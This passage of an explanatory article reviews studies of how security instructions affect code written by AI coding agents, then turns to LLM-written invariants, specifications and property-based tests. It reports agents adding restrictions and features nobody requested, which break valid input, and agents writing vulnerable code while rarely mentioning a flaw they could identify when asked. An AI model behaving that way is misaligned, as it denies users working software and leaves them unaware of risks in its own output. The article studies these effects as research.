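| Emphasis on function | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Emphasis on function and security | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |

In 240 attempts under each prompt, the security instruction produced ten more secure programs and 13 fewer functional ones, but only three more that were both. Measuring security alone would make the instruction look successful, although it barely increased the number of working programs a user could safely use. The comparison may exaggerate the functional loss, because the first prompt, besides lacking the security instruction, put special emphasis on verifying function.

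Security measures can break a program by adding restrictions that nobody requested, so that it rejects valid input. One task in the same paper was to store values in the header of a web response. A secure solution must reject line breaks, which could let an attacker add their own headers. One model that had received descriptions of possible weaknesses checked for line breaks, but it also required the language header to contain a single language. That rule rejects the valid value "en-US, en; q=0.9", which lists more than one language in order of preference. Another task was to write a function that lists the contents of a directory. A different model's code rejected every absolute path, though the specification allowed them.

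More specific guidance can do better, according to the paper's larger comparison on 119 tasks. The plain prompt gave no security instruction, while the guided prompt asked for secure code and described five weaknesses that might apply. On average across four open models, the guidance raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 51.7% to 61.9%, although the share that were functional fell from 73.0% to 69.5%. With Sonnet 5.5, both shares rose. The share that were functional and secure went from 81.2% to 86.6%, and the share that were functional went from 84.7% to 89.6%.

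Security guidance doesn't always make code less functional, but adding more of it can make the results worse. CodeGuarder, another system in the comparison, supplies explanations of vulnerabilities with examples of vulnerable and repaired code. With its guidance, Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs that were both functional and secure 69.6% of the time, compared with 81.2% without any security guidance.

### Other tests of reminders and guidelines

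BaxBench has models write the server side of web applications in 392 tasks, then tests the results with actual attacks. It tested 11 models with and without a generic security reminder. According to Andročec's summary, the reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, but not the others. Roughly half of the programs that worked were still open to attack. Andročec also cites a study by Kharma and colleagues of five models and four programming languages, in which prompting changed the types of weakness in the code but did not significantly reduce their number.

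*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) gave five models general secure coding guidelines and tested them on 105 functions from real Java projects. The guidelines were based partly on the types of weakness in the benchmark. They helped some models and harmed others, often because the resulting code didn't compile. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old, and even without guidelines the best of them produced a functional solution on the first attempt only 16.2% of the time. Log injection accounts for 56.2% of the tasks, so the benchmark measures how models handle that flaw more than it measures secure coding in general.

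Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, found no clear benefit from security instructions. Seven models wrote solutions to 185 Python tasks under two system messages, one of which told the model to validate all inputs, avoid functions that execute text as code, and handle errors without revealing internal details. This security message had no significant effect on correctness for any model, and the number of scanner findings rose for some models and fell for others. All seven models wrote more complex code with the message, and their programs grew by an average of 2.4 to 16.8 logical lines, depending on the model. An earlier run had suggested that the message made Gemini 2.5 Flash less accurate, but that effect disappeared when the researchers raised a limit on output length that had cut off some programs.

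This null result is weak evidence against security instructions because the scanners reported so few problems. On the 120 tasks that every model solved under both messages, one scanner reported between 8 and 21 findings for each combination of model and message, and 12 for the researchers' own solutions. The other scanner reported one finding in total across all 2,590 generated programs and the 185 reference solutions. Siddeeq and colleagues stress that they had no security tests for the individual tasks, so the programs may have become safer in ways that neither scanner could detect. The added length and complexity are better established, and they matter if someone has to review the code.

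### Insecure code nearby

Existing code in a project can also counteract a security instruction. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* measured this effect with agents from 2026 and tested the resulting code with attacks.

In the first of its two experiments, agents built 24 small web services in each of four programming frameworks. The project folder already contained up to five finished services, which the new one didn't need, and the researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each. Compared with an otherwise empty project, insecure existing services lowered the share of new services that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

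The effect was much larger when the task depended on the rest of the project. In the second experiment, agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. Similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary protection, such as a check that data fits in the space reserved for it, in one version but not the other. The missing code and its description were the same in both. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code was secure, but only 42% of the time when it wasn't. The average gap across five agents was 35.4 percentage points.

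The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt. The next table gives the gap between secure and insecure surroundings in the C and C++ projects, as a range across the five agents.

| Added sentence | Gap in secure implementations |
|---|---|
| None | 25–49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39–55 points |
| Be careful not to copy bugs, or follow security best practices | 11–32 points |

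The request to follow best practices was the generic reminder from BaxBench. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 100% of the time when the existing code was secure, up from 91%, and 68% of the time when the existing code was insecure, up from 42%. Insecure existing code therefore still lowered the rate by 32 points. In the first experiment, the reminder also substantially improved new services in empty projects for all three agents tested. Those services had to pass functional tests as well as resist attack, so the agents didn't simply sacrifice function for security.

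In the web services, agents warned about copying bugs gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style, which suggests that the warning made them rely less on existing code of any quality. Asking for consistent style is harmless in a secure project, but in an insecure one it can undo part of what a security instruction achieves. If the agent will see the faulty `export` function, the user would do better to fix it first than to warn the agent about it.

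The C and C++ results come from only 20 pairs of tasks, all concerning memory errors. A program counted as a success if it compiled and one known attack failed, so a security instruction could have broken the program's intended behavior without affecting the results.

### Telling compared with enforcing

After three agents in that study had written vulnerable C or C++ code, the researchers asked them whether it contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the relevant flaw in 69.9% of cases, but they rarely mentioned it unprompted. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, while GPT-6 Astra did so for none. When asked to explain the code, agents usually replied that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

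A separate review after the code is finished may therefore catch flaws that a reminder at the start doesn't prevent. The study didn't test whether the agents would then fix these flaws. The agents were also asked only about vulnerable programs, so we don't know how often they would report flaws in secure code.

An experiment with constrained diffusion compared telling a model to write secure code with enforcing constraints on its output. (Diffusion models refine a whole stretch of text in several passes, while most language models write from left to right.) With neither, 54.7% of the programs were secure. The instruction raised this to 58.7%, and enforcement raised it to 80.7%.

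Users of Claude Code or Codex can't normally control how the model generates text, but they can check the finished code. SecGent, the system in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, automates the checking. One agent writes a functional test and a security test before any code exists. A second agent writes the program without seeing the tests. If a test fails, the second agent receives the error and proposes a repair. SecGent keeps the repair only if it makes a failing test pass and doesn't break a passing one.

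On the 48 tasks above, SecGent with Sonnet 5.5 produced programs that were both functional and secure 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for Claude Code with the security instruction. SecGent also selects descriptions of relevant weaknesses, so the difference can't be attributed to the tests alone. On the full set of 119 tasks, Sonnet 5.5 scored 89.4% with the same descriptions but no feedback from tests, and 92.1% with feedback.

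The tests were most useful for restoring lost function. Across five models, repairs made 71 programs both functional and secure, and 66 of these had not been functional before. A user who adds a security instruction therefore has good reason to also keep ordinary input-output tests, including some for unusual but valid inputs such as the list of languages. Repairs also broke eleven programs that had been both functional and secure, often because SecGent had written a faulty test.

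### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the agent is building a new application or adding to an existing project. In a new application, the agent chooses the cookie settings, headers and error pages, so a single paragraph of security instructions can improve all of them. An existing project already has those settings, and the security of a new feature depends more on details such as how long a password check takes. Andročec offers this explanation for the contrast with SusVibes, but it is incomplete, because the generic reminder also helped agents working in existing C and C++ code. Agents in SusVibes always had at least a reminder, so its results can't contradict that finding.

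The effect also depends on the model. A generic reminder helps only if the model can identify which threats apply, which may be why it helped some of the models in BaxBench and all of the newer agents that received the same reminder in 2026. RealSec-bench and the SusVibes comparison of instructions used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence of how current agents respond to security instructions. But the loss of function with Sonnet 5.5 shows that newer models can still trade function for security.

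More specific security instructions leave the model less to work out, but they can include requirements that don't fit the program. In the SecGent comparison, describing weaknesses relevant to the task raised the share of good programs. In Andročec's experiment, the instructions included password hashing and sessions even for applications that needed neither, and the agents added both anyway.

Scanners and attacks also measure different things. A scanner counts suspicious patterns, so three missing headers are three findings, whether or not anyone could exploit them. An attack tests whether one behaviour can be exploited, so the security tests in SusVibes would not detect a missing header unless the task was about headers. The same instruction could easily reduce scanner findings by a third while leaving most working features open to attack. For a rule like the one for the document service,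 an attack is the better test.

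## Whether the invariants themselves are right

Proving or testing that a program satisfies an invariant is of little use if the invariant is false, trivial or incomplete. Only the user can judge whether it is, so Lahiri considers validating specifications the central bottleneck.

Models make all of these mistakes. Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, had models propose invariants for Java methods. One method converts a collection into a single object, but returns the input unchanged if it already has a suitable type. Given a simple prompt, a model proposed that the input's type is either suitable or not, which is trivial, and that the method always returns its input, which is false. Their system eventually found a useful invariant, that if the type is suitable, the result is the input. This is still incomplete because it doesn't cover inputs of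 other types.

### The "common elements" specification

Lahiri gives an example of an incomplete specification that got past experts. GPT-4 wrote it in Dafny for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". In Python, it amounts to two checks:

```
for item in result:
    assert item in a and item in b

assert len(result) == len(set(result))
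```

For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer contains 2 and 3. But an empty list also passes, because it has no items to fail the first check and no repeats to fail the second. A function that always returns an empty list therefore satisfies the specification for every input, and a verifier could prove that it does.

The mistake is in one symbol. The specification requires

*x* ∈ *result* ⇒ (*x* ∈ *a* and *x* ∈ *b*),

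where the arrow should be an equivalence (⇔). As written, it keeps the wrong items out but doesn't require the right ones to be there. The missing half is:

```
for item in a:
    if item in b:
        assert item in result
```

One of the published postconditions for removing duplicates had the same gap. The security rule for the document service has it too, because a service that refuses everybody would satisfy the rule. When an invariant specifies what a result must not contain, it helps to check whether an empty result would pass.

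An automated method found the mistake in the "common elements" specification. It also found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones in the same collection, all of which the human labellers had missed.

### Testing an invariant with examples

The method tests the specification against input-output examples, without needing a program. The specification must accept every correct pair, which tests soundness. Then the tester alters the output in each pair and counts how many altered pairs the specification rejects, which tests completeness.

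Here are the results for the inputs [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]:

| Output | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 2] | Accepts | Accepts |

The original specification rejects two of the five altered outputs, and the corrected one rejects four. The remaining output differs from the sample answer but is also correct if order doesn't matter. Because several outputs can be right, Lahiri measures completeness as a percentage and doesn't expect every specification to reach 100%. Someone still has to decide whether an altered output that passes is a harmless variation or a mistake.

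The choice of altered outputs affects whether they expose a faulty specification. In Lahiri's dialogue about shared elements, the user accepted [2, 3] and rejected an output with a repeated 2. The faulty specification does the same, so those two examples would not have exposed it, but an output with a missing element does. Lahiri notes that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and models make, and that a specification can pass a handful of examples and still reject correct behaviour elsewhere.

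### How well models write invariants

In an early study, published in 2024, Endres and colleagues had models write postconditions for Java methods in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large projects. According to Lahiri, a co-author, the postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that Daikon, an older tool for inferring invariants, had missed.

*CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications written by 15 newer models for both soundness and completeness. Each model read a description of a task and wrote a precondition and a postcondition as Python functions. The first part of the benchmark has 2,494 programming puzzles. To pass, a specification had to judge every test case correctly, which for a typical puzzle meant accepting 50 valid inputs and 50 correct input-output pairs, and rejecting 50 invalid inputs and about 68 wrong outputs. The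 wrong outputs were realistic mistakes because they came from faulty programs that models had written.

The second part uses the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers attached each specification to the relevant functions and ran the project's tests. Each specification had to hold in the repaired version and detect the bug in the original.

The table shows the percentage of specifications that met each requirement, for the model with the best overall result in each part.

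| Task | Model | Accepted all correct behaviour | Rejected all incorrect behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | GPT-5-mini | 82.0 | 59.7 | 47.0 |
| Real codebases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 20.2 |

Specifications for the puzzles were usually too loose, while those for real codebases were more often too strict. Chen and colleagues also compared these results with published scores for writing code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 77.2% of the SWE-bench problems, so it was much better at repairing the programs than at specifying what the repairs should do.

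These pass rates may make the specifications look less useful than they are. In the two models whose errors the researchers analysed, about half of the failures on puzzles concerned the type or range of a value, which may not matter if the program never receives such inputs. OpenAI's audit also found that some SWE-bench tests check behaviour the description doesn't mention, which a model can't specify from the description alone. Even imperfect specifications were of some use. When Qwen3-32B ranked ten candidate programs by its own specification, its first choice was correct 73.9% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a random choice.

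### Finding bugs with generated invariants

An incomplete set of invariants can still find bugs. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries, spread over 100 problems. Each bug violates a rule in the library's documentation but gets past the library's own tests, and ordinary random inputs rarely trigger it. Agents had to work out the rules from the documentation and write property-based tests. A test counted as finding a bug if it failed with the bug present and passed once the researchers removed only that bug.

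When the prompt asked for property-based tests, average recall (the share of bugs found) ranged from 42.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 81.2%. With an open-ended prompt, all the agents wrote example-based tests, and Opus 4.8 found only 39.3% of the bugs, mainly because it tended to stop after the first one. Sonnet 4.6 still found 76.7% with examples, and Grok did better with examples than with properties. Shukla and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark with different prompts, and it found 85–88% of the bugs.

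The two kinds of test failed for different reasons. In a sample of failures with the open-ended prompt, 59% involved a wrong expected output. With property-based tests, the most common problem was that the generator never produced the inputs that trigger the bug, so a test could miss the bug even if its invariant was right. In 31% of the sampled failures, the agent had set the tool to discard those inputs.

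Recall doesn't show how many of the invariants were false, because a test that wrongly rejects correct behaviour doesn't lower recall. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* provides evidence on this from ten widely used programs, including PyTorch, PostgreSQL, OpenSSH and the GCC compiler. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the names of 742 features, one at a time, with a version of the bug-hunting prompt by Maaz and colleagues. They ran the agent's tests for an hour per feature. Another agent filtered the failures, and the researchers reproduced each bug themselves before reporting it.

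| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, new and fixed | 23 |
| Confirmed, new and awaiting a fix | 42 |
| Confirmed, but others had already reported the bug | 44 |
| Awaiting a decision | 68 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| Total | 180 |

One confirmed bug was in the ArangoDB database's function for replacing every occurrence of one string within another. The agent's test required the same result as Python's own replacement function. The test failed on an empty string, for which ArangoDB returned null and a warning instead of an empty string. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The rest concerned wrong results like this one, which a test can detect only if it specifies what the result should be.

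Maintainers rejected very few reports, but this reflects the filtering more than the quality of the raw invariants. In an earlier part of the study, two of the researchers examined 30 randomly chosen failures from the agent's tests and judged nine to be real bugs (30%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 48%). The false alarms included tests that expected behaviour the documentation doesn't specify. An agent that changed the program after every failed test would often change correct code.

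In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model that judged the failures linked 193 of the specification-based agent's 204 failing tests to a candidate bug. However, the applications were newly generated and had nearly seven candidate bugs each. False alarms are probably a bigger problem in mature programs, which have fewer real bugs.

### What properties and examples each miss

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compares property-based tests with example-based tests on 16 HumanEval problems whose official solutions fail on unusual inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test for each problem. Each kind found 11 of the 16 faults, and together they found 13.

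| Fault | Found by | Why the other kind missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A Fibonacci function is too slow for large inputs | Properties | The examples stopped at 35, while the generator went up to 100 |
| A function that checks the case of dictionary keys ignores keys after the second | Properties | None of the handwritten dictionaries exposed it |
| A function turns two trailing spaces into one underscore instead of two | Examples | The generator didn't produce that string |
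| A function treats zero and negative numbers as prime | Examples | Every generator started at 1 |

Sixteen problems are too few to establish which kind is better, and the researchers found no significant difference (*p* = 1.00). In the Fibonacci case, the property required only that results not be negative, which is close to trivial. The test found the fault because the generator produced a large input that ran past the time limit, not because of the invariant. In the prime-number case, a single example for zero would have made up for the generator's narrow range.

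Before the comparison, the researchers had to remove 7 of Claude's 146 property-based tests (about 5%) and 48 of its 468 examples (about 10%) because they were faulty. The faulty examples had the wrong expected output.

### Invariants that come from the code

A model that derives invariants from a program may mistake the program's bugs for intended behaviour. Suppose an agent reads the document service's faulty `export` function, which checks only that the visitor has logged in. The agent could reasonably infer that any logged-in user may export any document. The program would pass a test of that rule on every input, even though it lets Ben export Ana's budget.

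Running the program doesn't show whether its invariants are right. Arvan and colleagues' system keeps an invariant proposed by a model only if the program's existing tests never violate it. In a manual check, 18% of a sample of the invariants it kept didn't hold in general, compared with 76% for Daikon. Even an invariant that does hold can be an accurate description of a program that does the wrong thing.

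According to Shukla and colleagues, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) measured this bias on small Python functions in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*. A model that read the faulty code before writing tests tended to treat the bug as intended behavior. Models wrote effective tests when they received an explicit list of rules, but not when they received only the ordinary task description. People wrote the rules. The model that received them never saw the code, so it couldn't use the code to find awkward inputs that the rules didn't mention.

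Shukla and colleagues tried to keep both advantages. In early checks, their agent still wrote tests that followed the code closely even when it was given the requirements, so they made it write its first invariants before opening the code. It could add more afterwards, but it could not use the code to decide what was correct.

One of the bugs that only this agent found was in an application for storing code, which had to keep every change it accepted. When two people submitted changes to the same branch at once, the application accepted both, but one disappeared from the history. The function had no comment or locking code that suggested this rule, so the code-based agent had nothing to derive it from.

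The code-based agent found other bugs that no requirements document would suggest. One application checked new usernames as typed but stored some unusual characters in a slightly different form, so users with those characters in their usernames couldn't log in. Mishandled input accounted for 49% of the bugs that only the code-based agent found, compared with 16% of those that only the other agent found.

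In a more closely matched comparison, an agent that derived its invariants only from the requirements found fewer candidate bugs than one that derived them only from the code. So the requirements are an important source of invariants, but they don't replace reading the code. Shukla and colleagues also expect their method to work less well when the requirements are thin or out of date, a serious limitation for users who write two-sentence prompts.

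### What is left for the user

People find invariants hard to write too. Goldstein and colleagues (2024) interviewed practitioners for *Property-Based Testing in Practice*. According to Shukla and colleagues, the practitioners valued properties as a record of what the code should do, but said the main obstacle to using property-based testing was finding good ones.

Models can supply candidate invariants, but someone still has to judge them. Kim (2026), in *Happiness U-Curve*, suggests both trying to prove a candidate and testing it on the real system. In one of her examples, a program splits a table into groups, and the candidate property is that the total number of rows is at least the number in the largest group. This is true and provable, but for groups of three and four rows it accepts any total of four or more. A stronger property, that the total equals the sum of the groups, accepts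 only seven. Proofs and tests can support both properties, but they don't show that the first is too weak.

The user may find it easier to judge an invariant by the outputs it accepts. TiCoder asks users about outputs on which candidate programs disagree, and an agent could similarly ask about altered outputs that an invariant fails to reject. For the "common elements" specification, it could ask whether an empty list is an acceptable answer for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. A user who can't read Dafny can answer that, and if the answer is no, the specification is incomplete.
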